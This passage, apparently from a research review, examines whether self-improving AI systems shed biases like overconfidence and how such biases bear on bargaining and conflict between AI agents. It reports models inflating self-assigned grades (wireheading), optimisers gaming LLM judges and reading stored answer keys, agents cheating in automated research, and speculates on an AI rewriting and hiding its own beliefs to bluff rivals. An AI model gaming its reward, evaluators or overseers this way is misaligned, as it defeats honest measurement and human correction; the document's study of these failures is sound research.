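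Later methods add other safeguards, such as detecting when correct answers are disappearing from the votes and intervening before a wrong majority takes hold. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that the safeguards reduce confirmation bias but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

### Training on self-assigned grades

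A majority vote is related to correctness when training starts, but a grade that the model awards itself may not be. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, doing simple arithmetic such as adding and subtracting single digits, and summarising a news story in one sentence. In one version of the experiment, the model graded each of its answers from 0 to 1 and received that grade as its reward. In another, it still graded itself, but an external score set the reward. In the control, the external score set the reward and the model gave no grade.

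When one of the models, Llama, set its own reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy, measured as overlap with a reference summary, stayed near 0.05. In the control version, its accuracy was about 0.20. If honest grading would give the model a reward of 0.2, giving itself a grade of 1 adds 0.8 in every round, however bad the summary is. Manipulating a reward signal like this, without doing the task better, is called wireheading.

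When a model's reward is the grade it gives its own work, it can inflate the grade without overrating the work. The version in which the grade had no effect on the reward is better evidence of bias, because it removed the incentive to inflate. In that version, the model was still considerably overconfident about summaries, the task where quality is hardest to judge. Its grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. For arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the excess was close to zero or negative.

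The other model, Mistral, still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so real learning can occur alongside corrupted self-evaluation. Both models were small by current standards. Africa and Ting allow that larger ones might not inflate their grades, or might do so in ways that are harder to notice.

### Using another model as the judge

Developers can give the judging to a separate model, so that the system can't give itself full marks. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on several months of running systems this way for contract review, legal compliance and code quality. An agent did the work by following written instructions, called a prompt. An optimiser, also a language model, rewrote the prompt to raise the agent's score, and a judge model supplied much of that score.

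In one loop, the agent had to explain why a contract clause broke the rules, and the judge compared its explanation with a human reviewer's. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with stock phrases full of terms the judge rewarded. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding faulty clauses. The optimiser found this weakness in the judge without being told about it, by trying changes and keeping those that scored well.

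The judges also had biases. One gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness because its code looked conventional. A human expert gave it 1 because the program never released the memory it used and would crash under sustained load. Another judge praised a program's error handling as "defensive" when the code silently discarded every error. Both judges were too generous, and an optimiser can exploit an error that always goes in the same direction.

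Wahi tried to correct the code judge by rewriting its instructions four times, with stricter definitions and explicit limits on certain scores. The rewrites did not help. The judge matched the reference score for 25 of 54 programs before them and 23 afterwards. Wahi then made the judge write its reasons before its score instead of after it, which may have helped, as it then matched 28.

This evidence is limited. The gain was only five programs, and most of the reference scores came from a model that Wahi had tuned to imitate human experts. The report covers only one developer's systems, and its pass rates come from single runs.

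### Biases that a judge may never see

A trait might also pass from one model to another through data that look harmless. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded anything that was not a number and trained a related "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes picked up the obsession with cats, even though a judge inspecting the training data would have seen only numbers.

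The effect seems fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on the settings of LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it weakened when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed from those used in training. In one test, a student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the original instructions and 13% with none, compared with 9% before training.

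Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unstable way to transmit behaviour. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI models, but Nief and colleagues could not examine how those models are trained because OpenAI does not publish the details. Both groups studied mainly harmless preferences, such as favourite animals, so it is still unknown whether overconfidence could spread this way.

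A more ordinary problem is that the model may have the bias before the loop begins. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict huge amounts of text, then fine-tune it on much smaller sets of examples. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) asked which stage is responsible for 32 cognitive biases. One was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. To test for it, they compared the share of something a model would allocate when they did and did not first ask whether the share should be more than 74%.

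Researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models on each of two datasets. If the biases came from fine-tuning, models fine-tuned on the same data should have similar biases, but a model's biases mostly resembled those of models with the same pretraining. Grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping them by fine-tuning data scored 0.03, on a scale where 0 means no separation between groups and 1 means perfect separation. Both scores are low, so the groups overlapped a lot, but the researchers found the same pattern in versions of two other models.

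The fine-tuning data were ordinary instruction-following examples, not designed to remove biases, so the study doesn't show that deliberate correction would fail. The models are also several generations old, and some of the biases concern choices more than beliefs. Still, the study suggests that a self-improvement loop won't remove such biases as a side effect of training for something else. If the same pretrained model also does the judging, the judge is likely to share any bias that came from pretraining.

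### Loops with an external check

In training with verifiable rewards, a program compares the model's answers with known solutions or runs tests on its code. Shafayat and colleagues trained the same model on the same DAPO problems, using either the real answers or the model's own most common answers. Training on the real answers kept improving the model after training on its most common answers had begun to make it worse. At its best, the self-judged model reached about 75% of the final performance of the model trained on real answers.

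In the 100-question example, the model gives correct answers 20% of the time on the 40 questions it usually gets wrong. An external check rewards those answers and training makes them more common, so the bias shrinks even if the model never detects it.

The program in this experiment checked only the final answer, so a lucky guess received the same reward as sound reasoning. Such a reward also doesn't encourage a model to answer "I don't know". If the model has a 10% chance of guessing correctly, a guess gets an average reward of 0.1, while "I don't know" gets 0. The reward can therefore make a model more accurate without making it better calibrated. It also can't be used for questions whose answers nobody can check.

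In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used external tests to judge changes that an agent made to its own code. Their system tries each change on programming tasks because they think the proofs required by Schmidhuber's Gödel machine are impossible in practice.

The system starts with one agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from its archive. That agent reads the records of its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The system tests the new version and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. On one set of programming tasks, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, and on another from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model itself never changed. The gains came from changes to the code around it, such as better editing tools and a step for reviewing solutions.

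The archive also keeps agents with low scores, and any of them may be picked later. This partly addresses the problem of options that an agent never tries, because a change that looks useless at first can still lead to a better one. Results were worse when the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest version. They were also worse when the original agent made all the changes, so the agents' improvements to themselves helped them improve further.

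The external check here was a set of programming tests. The agents could not change the tests or the rules for picking agents from the archive, so the experiment does not show what they would have done with control over their own evaluation. The tests measured only programming, so nothing in the loop would have revealed whether the language model was overconfident about something else.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) came closer to testing whether AI can correct biases. In the study, agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten faults in smaller models. Three are similar to epistemic biases: giving in to a user's mistaken belief, making claims that a source doesn't support, and answering confidently without knowing. The others included deception and helping with harmful requests.

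Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method and train the target model with it for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks, whose test questions the agents never saw. The overall score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method that failed to help on even one benchmark scored zero. The program also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

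For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had not been told about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents had worked with only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over to new tests, so using several different checks was important.

The researchers also gave some agents ideas from people with experience in AI safety, and these agents did no better than the rest. This supports the claim that AI can correct faults without human advice on how. But people had chosen the ten faults and the benchmarks that measured them, so the agents didn't have to discover that anything was wrong.

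Monitoring caught agents trying to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, deliberately exploiting the optimizer's curse. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts. However, Claude Opus 4.8 both ran the agents and reviewed the suspected cheating, so the review could have missed some of the same things as the agents.

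In most of these experiments, a strong model corrected a weaker one. Chen and colleagues also came closer to self-improvement by having Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on automated audits of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full safety training.

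The benchmarks and audits could measure only faults that somebody had already described. Chen and colleagues list new and rare faults as an unsolved problem, because without a benchmark the agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the corrections would last through a lot of further training on other tasks. To remove biases nobody had noticed, a self-improving agent would first have to create the kind of tests that people supplied here.

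### When the external check is wrong

A loop will also follow a mistaken external check. In one of Wahi's compliance loops, human reviewers had decided which contract clauses broke the rules, and a program converted their decisions into labels. If a certain piece of text was missing from a record, the program labelled the clause acceptable, even where the reviewer had called it a violation in a comment.

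An agreement that lacked compulsory tax clauses was labelled "compliant". The agent correctly reported that the clauses were missing, but the judge followed the label and counted this as a false alarm. The optimiser then raised the agent's score by deleting the tax rules from its prompt, which made the agent worse at its job. The cause was an incorrect label that did not depend on the agent's judgement, and the judge's own biases played no part.

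In another loop, an optimiser meant to improve a judge replaced all of the judge's scoring instructions with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing usable scores, so the software filled in 3 out of 5 for everything. Human scores happened to be closer on average to 3 than to the judge's earlier scores, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop selected the placeholder as the best version, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

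An error like this can outlast the faulty check. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026) on agents that could rewrite their own code and their procedure for improving it. Some of the test tasks involved websites that certified their own identity instead of having an independent authority confirm it. In response, one agent added a permanent instruction to skip identity checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on tests without this flaw. Presumably the later tests did not penalise insecure code enough for the loop to remove the instruction.

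Wahi found a useful safeguard by accident. An agent could pass one of the 47 cases in a contract test only by reporting an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest agent would do. Some agents still scored 47 because they had found a stored copy of the answers. Without access to the copy, the score was 32. Wahi now plants impossible cases on purpose, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. He also lets simple mechanical rules overrule the judge model. Stock phrases can sway the judge but not the rules, though the rules can't assess the quality of an explanation.

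### How far AI systems now improve themselves

AI companies already use their models to develop new ones. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26% figure, so the figure depends partly on AI self-evaluation.

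This kind of feedback loop doesn't necessarily keep accelerating by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes feedback loops, in which a system's outputs become inputs to its later versions, from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI is enough to speed up progress even if the supply of human labour and computing power stops growing. Anthropic's figure is evidence of a feedback loop, but it doesn't show whether progress would keep speeding up if the company stopped adding staff and computers.

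*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a number similar to the reproduction number of an infectious disease to distinguish self-improvement that fades from self-improvement that grows. The number compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. If each improvement leads to 0.8 of a further improvement in the next development cycle, the effect fades, and one initial improvement produces five in total, counting the first. If the number is 1.1, every cycle adds more than the one before. The speed of progress is not enough to tell which case applies, because progress can be fast while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible.

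Both papers are about capability, and a system can become more capable while keeping its biases. Few studies have checked whether this happens. In the work Pu and colleagues reviewed, researchers who tested systems with reusable improvement procedures focused on capability gains and paid less attention to whether the systems still met other requirements or whether people could still correct them.

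## Would self-correcting AI systems stop fighting by mistake?

In the dispute between agents A and B over a prize of 100, a fight is really worth only 40 to each. Both would do better with any split that gives each more than 40, such as 50–50, 45–55 or 59–41.

Fearon calls this set of divisions the bargaining range. If A would win with probability p, and a fight would cost the agents c_A and c_B as shares of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between

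p − c_A and p + c_B.

For A and B, who have even chances of winning and would each lose 10 by fighting, that range is 0.4 to 0.6. It exists because a fight would use up 20 that the agents could otherwise divide between them. Fearon assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that they can divide the prize. If they can't divide it, a side payment can often make up for that.

But each agent puts its own chance at 70%, so each demands at least 60. Their demands add up to 120, so no division of 100 will satisfy both.

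### How accurate the agents have to be

Call the agents' estimates of their own chances p_A and p_B. A peaceful division exists as long as their minimum demands add up to no more than the whole prize, which means that

p_A + p_B − 1 ≤ c_A + c_B.

The left side is the amount by which the sum of the two estimates exceeds 100%, and the right side is the total loss from fighting. If both agents overrate themselves by the same amount b, the left side is 2b. The right side is 0.2, so b can be at most 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

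A and B could therefore avoid this war without becoming ideally rational, or even estimating their chances accurately. If each lowered its estimate from 70% to 60%, each would accept 50, and they could split the prize evenly. They could also avoid the war if B alone corrected its estimate, because B would then accept 40 and A would get the 60 it demands.

How much bias the agents can afford depends on the cost of fighting.

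| Cost of a fight to each agent | Shares that accurate agents would accept | Largest bias that still allows peace |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 to 70 | 20 points |
| 10 | 40 to 60 | 10 points |
| 5 | 45 to 55 | 5 points |
| 1 | 49 to 51 | 1 point |

How much bias A and B can have without fighting depends on how much they would lose by fighting, relative to the prize. If the prize were 1,000 and each would still lose only 10 by fighting, they could stay at peace only with a bias of no more than 1 point. An AI that could restore itself from a backup after a defeat might lose very little by fighting, and would then need much more accurate beliefs to stay at peace.

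Some bias below the limit may still be dangerous. If each agent overrates itself by 8 points, each demands at least 48, so they have to find a division between 48 and 52 instead of between 40 and 60. Two hard bargainers could easily fail to agree on one.

Removing bias doesn't remove random error, either. Suppose the agents are right on average, but each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. In about 8% of disputes, their two estimates will add up to more than 120%, and they won't be able to settle. If a fight costs each agent only 5, the figure rises to 24%.

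### Could they notice that they can't both be right?

Neither agent can find its error by checking its own beliefs. But if A and B compared estimates, they would see that at least one of them must be wrong, because 70% and 70% add up to 140%. If they split the correction equally, each would arrive at 50%.

Fearon gives three reasons why two sides might disagree about who would win. Emotion may distort their estimates, as when leaders come to believe their own rhetoric about the courage of their soldiers. The question may be so complex that analysts reach different answers from the same facts. Or each side may have private information, for example about its weapons or its plans. He counts only private information as a fully rational cause, because of an argument by the economist John Harsanyi that rational agents with the same information should reach the same probabilities. Robert Aumann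 proved a related result in 1976: rational agents can't knowingly "agree to disagree" about how likely something is. (Both results assume that the agents start from the same prior.)

Self-correction could remove emotional distortions, and more computing power would help with complexity, but neither gives A access to B's secrets. Comparing estimates also works only if the agents report them honestly. An agent that seems sure of winning can demand a larger share, so each has a reason to exaggerate and knows that the other does too. A could then attribute the whole excess to B's bluffing and keep its 70% estimate.

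### Mutual optimism in language models

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested whether language models overestimate their chances of winning debates against each other. Ten models held 60 debates on six policy motions. In each debate, both sides gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, they privately rated their confidence of winning from 0 to 100. From the second round on, each model could read its opponent's earlier speeches.

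In other versions, each model debated a copy of itself. Some of these models were also told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%. The last column of the table compares their final confidence with 50%.

| Debate | Confidence after the opening | Confidence at the end | Overconfidence at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 33.3 points |
| Between copies | 64.1% | 75.2% | 25.2 points |
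| Between copies that knew their chance was 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 7.1 points |

If these models had been in A and B's position, only those given their odds would have stayed within the 10-point limit on average. Even those models became more confident during the debate, although nothing in it could have changed their odds.

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended at least 75% confident of winning. Prasad and Nguyen call this logically impossible, but it could happen in a single debate even if both models were rational, because neither had seen the other's latest speech and private information can make rational agents disagree. Across all the debates, though, well-calibrated estimates would average 50%, since exactly one side wins each debate. The models' estimates averaged 83.3%.

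Confidence rose more slowly when Prasad and Nguyen asked the models to think about why their opponent could win. It went from 67% to 70% over the debate, which still left the models about 20 points too confident. Telling them that the opponent was a highly skilled debater hardly changed their opening confidence, which was 63.9%.

Prasad and Nguyen told the models to think of their confidence as a bet in dollars, but the amount someone would bet needn't equal the probability they give to winning. The models also had nothing to lose, could not settle, and never learned who had won, so they could not correct themselves from experience. All ten models are now several generations old. Prasad and Nguyen found no sign that the larger or more capable ones were less overconfident, but the ten cover only a narrow range by today's standards. For comparison, an earlier study of college debaters found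 that people put their chances of winning at 65% on average.

### Crises and negotiations

In a more recent experiment that was closer to war, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation and their own abilities, forecast the other's next move, announced an intention, and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Payne scored the actions, which ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, on a scale that the models couldn't see. Returning to the starting position scored 0, threatening a strategic nuclear attack scored 850 and all-out nuclear war scored 1,000.

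In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts of its opponent's action were off by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate how aggressive its opponents would be.

Deadlines led to worse mistakes. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained when it had plenty of time, and its opponents learned to expect that. In one game with a deadline, Claude was well ahead on the second-to-last turn and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. Gemini made similar mistakes in two games, and in one it had noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real attack. The opponents had drawn a reasonable lesson from GPT-5.2's record, but that record came from situations in which GPT-5.2 had no reason to take risks.

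The models could also describe a possible bias and fail to act on it. Playing against a copy of itself, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", but escalated to a strategic nuclear threat on the same turn. GPT-5.2 noted that its awareness of uncertainty had not improved its predictions, but kept making the same kind of prediction. GPT-5.2 was quicker to find fault with others. When Claude repeatedly did more than it had announced, GPT-5.2 blamed "poor self-calibration", although Claude did so deliberately.

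Payne's scale included eight ways to concede, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest action they took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices. As with any self-confirming belief, a player that never concedes can't learn how its rival would respond to a concession.

It's unclear how much of this would carry over to a real crisis. The models were playing a role, and every game had a winner, which may have given them little reason to look for a compromise. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios. He also measured how well the models predicted each other's moves, not how well they judged their chances of winning, so the games can't show whether the players' estimates of those chances were too high for a peaceful division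 to exist.

Experiments on ordinary negotiation suggest that accurate beliefs about the other side aren't enough to reach good deals. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) describes experiments in which some agents were told what their negotiating partner wanted. The agents understood this information accurately and used it early in their reasoning, but it didn't reliably get them better deals. They often offered what the partner valued without asking for what they themselves valued most in return, and the final agreement depended heavily on the opening offers. When the researchers made the agents state what they wanted in exchange for each concession, their individual offers looked more strategic, but the agreements were no more efficient.

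*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) is more encouraging. It compares language models that bargain over supply contracts with a Bayesian benchmark, in which rational agents agree within two rounds whenever both can gain from a deal. More capable models achieved more of the available gains and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off than no deal. If this trend continues, more capable systems should also be better at finding a settlement once their beliefs allow one. But in a supply negotiation neither side can attack the other, so the study doesn't show how these models would bargain under threat.

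### When overconfidence pays

According to the motive claim, an agent wants to remove its biases because they lead to worse results. But in a dispute between agents A and B, A's results also depend on what B does, and B may give way if A overrates itself.

Suppose B's estimate is accurate and B can see the least that A will accept. Each agent first gets its minimum, and the two then split the rest equally.

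| A's belief that it would win | The least A will accept | What A gets | What B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 60% | 50 | 55 | 45 |
| 70% | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 75% | 65 | 40 (they fight) | 40 (they fight) |

A's real chance is 50% in every row. Its overconfidence earns it up to 10 extra, as long as the bias stays within 20 points. If A corrected the bias, it would lose that advantage.

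The same is true of B. If each agent had the bias that works best against an accurate opponent, each would believe it had a 70% chance. They would then fight and get 40 each, whereas two accurate agents would get 50 each.

In *What to Maximize if You Must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel prove a much more general result. In almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's payoffs, some amount of distortion benefits the player because of how it changes the opponents' behaviour. A player that is already doing its best loses almost nothing by acting slightly differently, but its opponents' reactions can bring a noticeable gain. They conclude that evolution won't eliminate such distortions. In the published version (2007), they add that distortions can survive even when opponents observe them imperfectly.

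Their theorem is about what players want, but similar results exist for what players believe. *On the Evolutionary Emergence of Optimism* (Heifetz and Spiegel, 2000) shows that optimists can do better than realists in many kinds of competition and cooperation. *The Evolution of Biased Perceptions* (Heifetz and Spiegel, 2001) shows that agents who perceive the world with a bias and don't update by Bayes' rule can take over a whole population, even if their rivals can't always tell who is biased.

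Overconfidence can pay even when rivals can't see it at all. Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, which *Nature* published in 2011, model a contest in which two agents each decide whether to claim a prize:

- If only one claims it, that agent gets the prize without a fight.
- If both claim it, they fight, both pay the cost, and the stronger agent gets the prize.
- If neither claims it, neither gets anything.

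Each agent claims the prize if it thinks it is stronger than its rival. But it estimates the rival's strength with some error, and it may also overrate or underrate its own. Selection then favours whichever level of confidence earns the most.

When agents' errors about their rivals are all the same size and the prize is worth more than 1.5 times the cost of a fight, the only stable population is one where every agent overrates itself by exactly the size of that error. When the errors vary in size, overconfidence wins if the prize is worth more than about 0.7 times the cost, and underconfidence wins if it is worth less. Unbiased agents are stable only at exactly that threshold. The less the agents know about their rivals, the larger the winning bias. For A and B, the prize is worth 10 times the cost, which is above both thresholds.

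Overconfidence wins because an agent loses far more by wrongly holding back than by wrongly claiming the prize. If A is stronger but holds back because it overestimates B, it gives up at least 90. If A is weaker and claims the prize by mistake, it loses 10 at most, and it gets the full 100 if B also misjudges and holds back. An agent that leans towards claiming will make the smaller mistake more often and the larger one less often.

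An agent that can calculate expected utility doesn't need a false belief to decide when to claim the prize. Even if A is certain that B will claim it, claiming is worthwhile for A whenever A's chance of winning is above 10%. A could estimate that chance accurately and use this rule. In Johnson and Fowler's model, agents instead claim only when they think they are stronger, and their overconfidence makes up for the crudeness of that rule. Johnson and Fowler describe overconfidence as a shortcut that gives similar results with less thought.

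*On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases* (Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues, 2013) criticises explanations of this kind for neglecting the difference between a bias in an agent's thinking and a bias in its results. It points out that, of the two, only a bias in thinking can be optimal. A self-correcting AI could remove a bias in its thinking without doing any worse, provided it also changed the decision rule the bias was compensating for.

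Removing the agents' overconfidence wouldn't necessarily stop them from fighting. In Johnson and Fowler's contest, two accurate agents that each have a 50% chance of winning would both claim the prize under the better rule. They would then fight every time, because the contest has no way for them to settle.

In other models, accurate beliefs have the advantage. *The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews* (Gavrilets and Seabright, 2025) studies agents that are biased towards thinking either that one person's gain is another's loss or that everyone can gain. When agents meet at random, the more accurate belief drives out the less accurate one. False beliefs can survive if some agents are more likely to meet than others, or if agents tend to copy the majority.

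*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* argues that many earlier models of evolving preferences artificially restrict the players' strategies. It finds that the models' predictions can still hold if strategies carry a penalty that depends on their complexity. This penalty might be small for an advanced AI, which would then have less use for a distortion that stands in for a more detailed strategy.

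All these models describe selection, which can preserve a bias whether or not the agent knows about it. Developers could also select for biases by accident. Clifton warns that training may favour spite if it rewards agents for doing better than their opponents, because harming an opponent improves an agent's relative score. Training on contests like Johnson and Fowler's might similarly favour overconfidence, and the agent would already have that bias when it began to examine itself.

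### Firmness without self-deception

A gets 60 in the table because B knows that A will refuse anything less. The false belief matters only because it makes A refuse. A could know that its chance is 50% and still commit to rejecting any offer below 60. If B believed this commitment, B would have the same reason to give way.

Omohundro allows something similar as an exception to his rule that an agent will protect its goals, and credits the idea to Carl Shulman. An agent might give itself a desire for revenge, even revenge that would do it more harm than good, and show this to its opponents to deter attacks. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) likewise suggests that an AGI might change its goals to become better at bargaining, making promises and threats, and resisting blackmail. This would work only if others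 could see at least part of its goals.

A change of goals or a commitment has an advantage over a false belief, because A can still use its accurate estimate for other decisions. An agent that believed it had a 70% chance of winning would also bet too much on the fight, prepare too little for defeat, and undervalue a test of the odds.

A false belief might be more useful to an agent that can't make its commitments credible. Johnson and Fowler quote the biologist Robert Trivers, who suggested that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. An AI whose rivals could read its beliefs might be unable to bluff, but it could rewrite its estimate to 70% and delete its memory of the change. By its original estimate, this could be worth 10 to it. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it gives A a reason to look at free evidence only when looking doesn't change how B behaves.

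But if B can inspect A well enough to know what A believes, B can probably also see what A has committed to do. So deliberate self-deception seems worthwhile only for an agent whose beliefs are easier for others to check than its commitments. The motive claim is more likely to hold for an agent that can commit openly, because accurate beliefs don't put it at a disadvantage in a dispute.

Self-correcting agents can still end up at war. If A and B each commit to accepting no less than 60% of what they are disputing, they will fight, even if both know that each has a 50% chance of winning. Clifton lists incompatible commitments among the causes of conflict between rational agents, and all of those causes would remain if the agents had no biases.

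### Whether the correction would come in time

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), Clifton argues that AI systems may be able to start destructive conflicts some time before they can avoid all these causes of conflict. Advanced AIs might eventually do so, for example by letting others inspect copies of themselves to prove what they intend. An early system might have the means to attack but be unable to modify itself, design a successor, or reflect on its own thinking well enough to foresee a conflict. It would then be little better than people at avoiding one.

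Suppose A starts with 20 points of overconfidence, and each round of self-modification removes 30% of its bias and adds back 10%. A and an equally biased B need four rounds to get below the limit if each side would lose 10 in a fight, and fourteen if each would lose only 1. An agent that becomes able to fight while losing little before it has finished those rounds is in danger of fighting by mistake until it finishes them.

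Competition could also make agents put off the changes they need. Clifton points out that designing a more transparent successor might be slow and difficult, and an agent that put its effort into this could fall behind a rival that didn't. Becoming better at making commitments could even do harm at first. If agents get somewhat better at making credible threats but still can't reach a reliable peace, they may threaten more often and carry out more of their threats.

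A commitment can also preserve the effects of a bias after the bias is gone. Suppose A and B each believe they have a 70% chance of winning, and each binds itself permanently to refuse less than 60. A year later, both correct their estimates to 50%. They now know that a fight is worth 40 to each of them and an even split is worth 50, but their commitments still force them to fight.

The agents could avoid fighting by mistake if they corrected their estimates before committing to demands, but an agent that waits risks letting the other commit first. If B commits itself to 60 while A is still checking its estimate, A can accept 40 or fight for an expected 40. If A had committed first, B would have faced that choice instead. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it has found its mistakes, and an overconfident agent will also underestimate the chance that committing early will lead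 to a war it loses.

Conditional commitments would reduce the danger. A could promise to refuse any offer worth less than a fight by its latest estimate, so its minimum would fall from 60 to 40 when it corrected its belief. But A might prefer a fixed demand of 60, because that gives it more bargaining power. Clifton suggests that agents could add a clause to their commitments that has them bargain again instead of going to war if their demands turn out to be incompatible. They would need to adopt the clause before that happened, so Clifton also proposes that developers work out which kinds of reasoning about commitments the overseers of early systems should encourage and which they should forbid.
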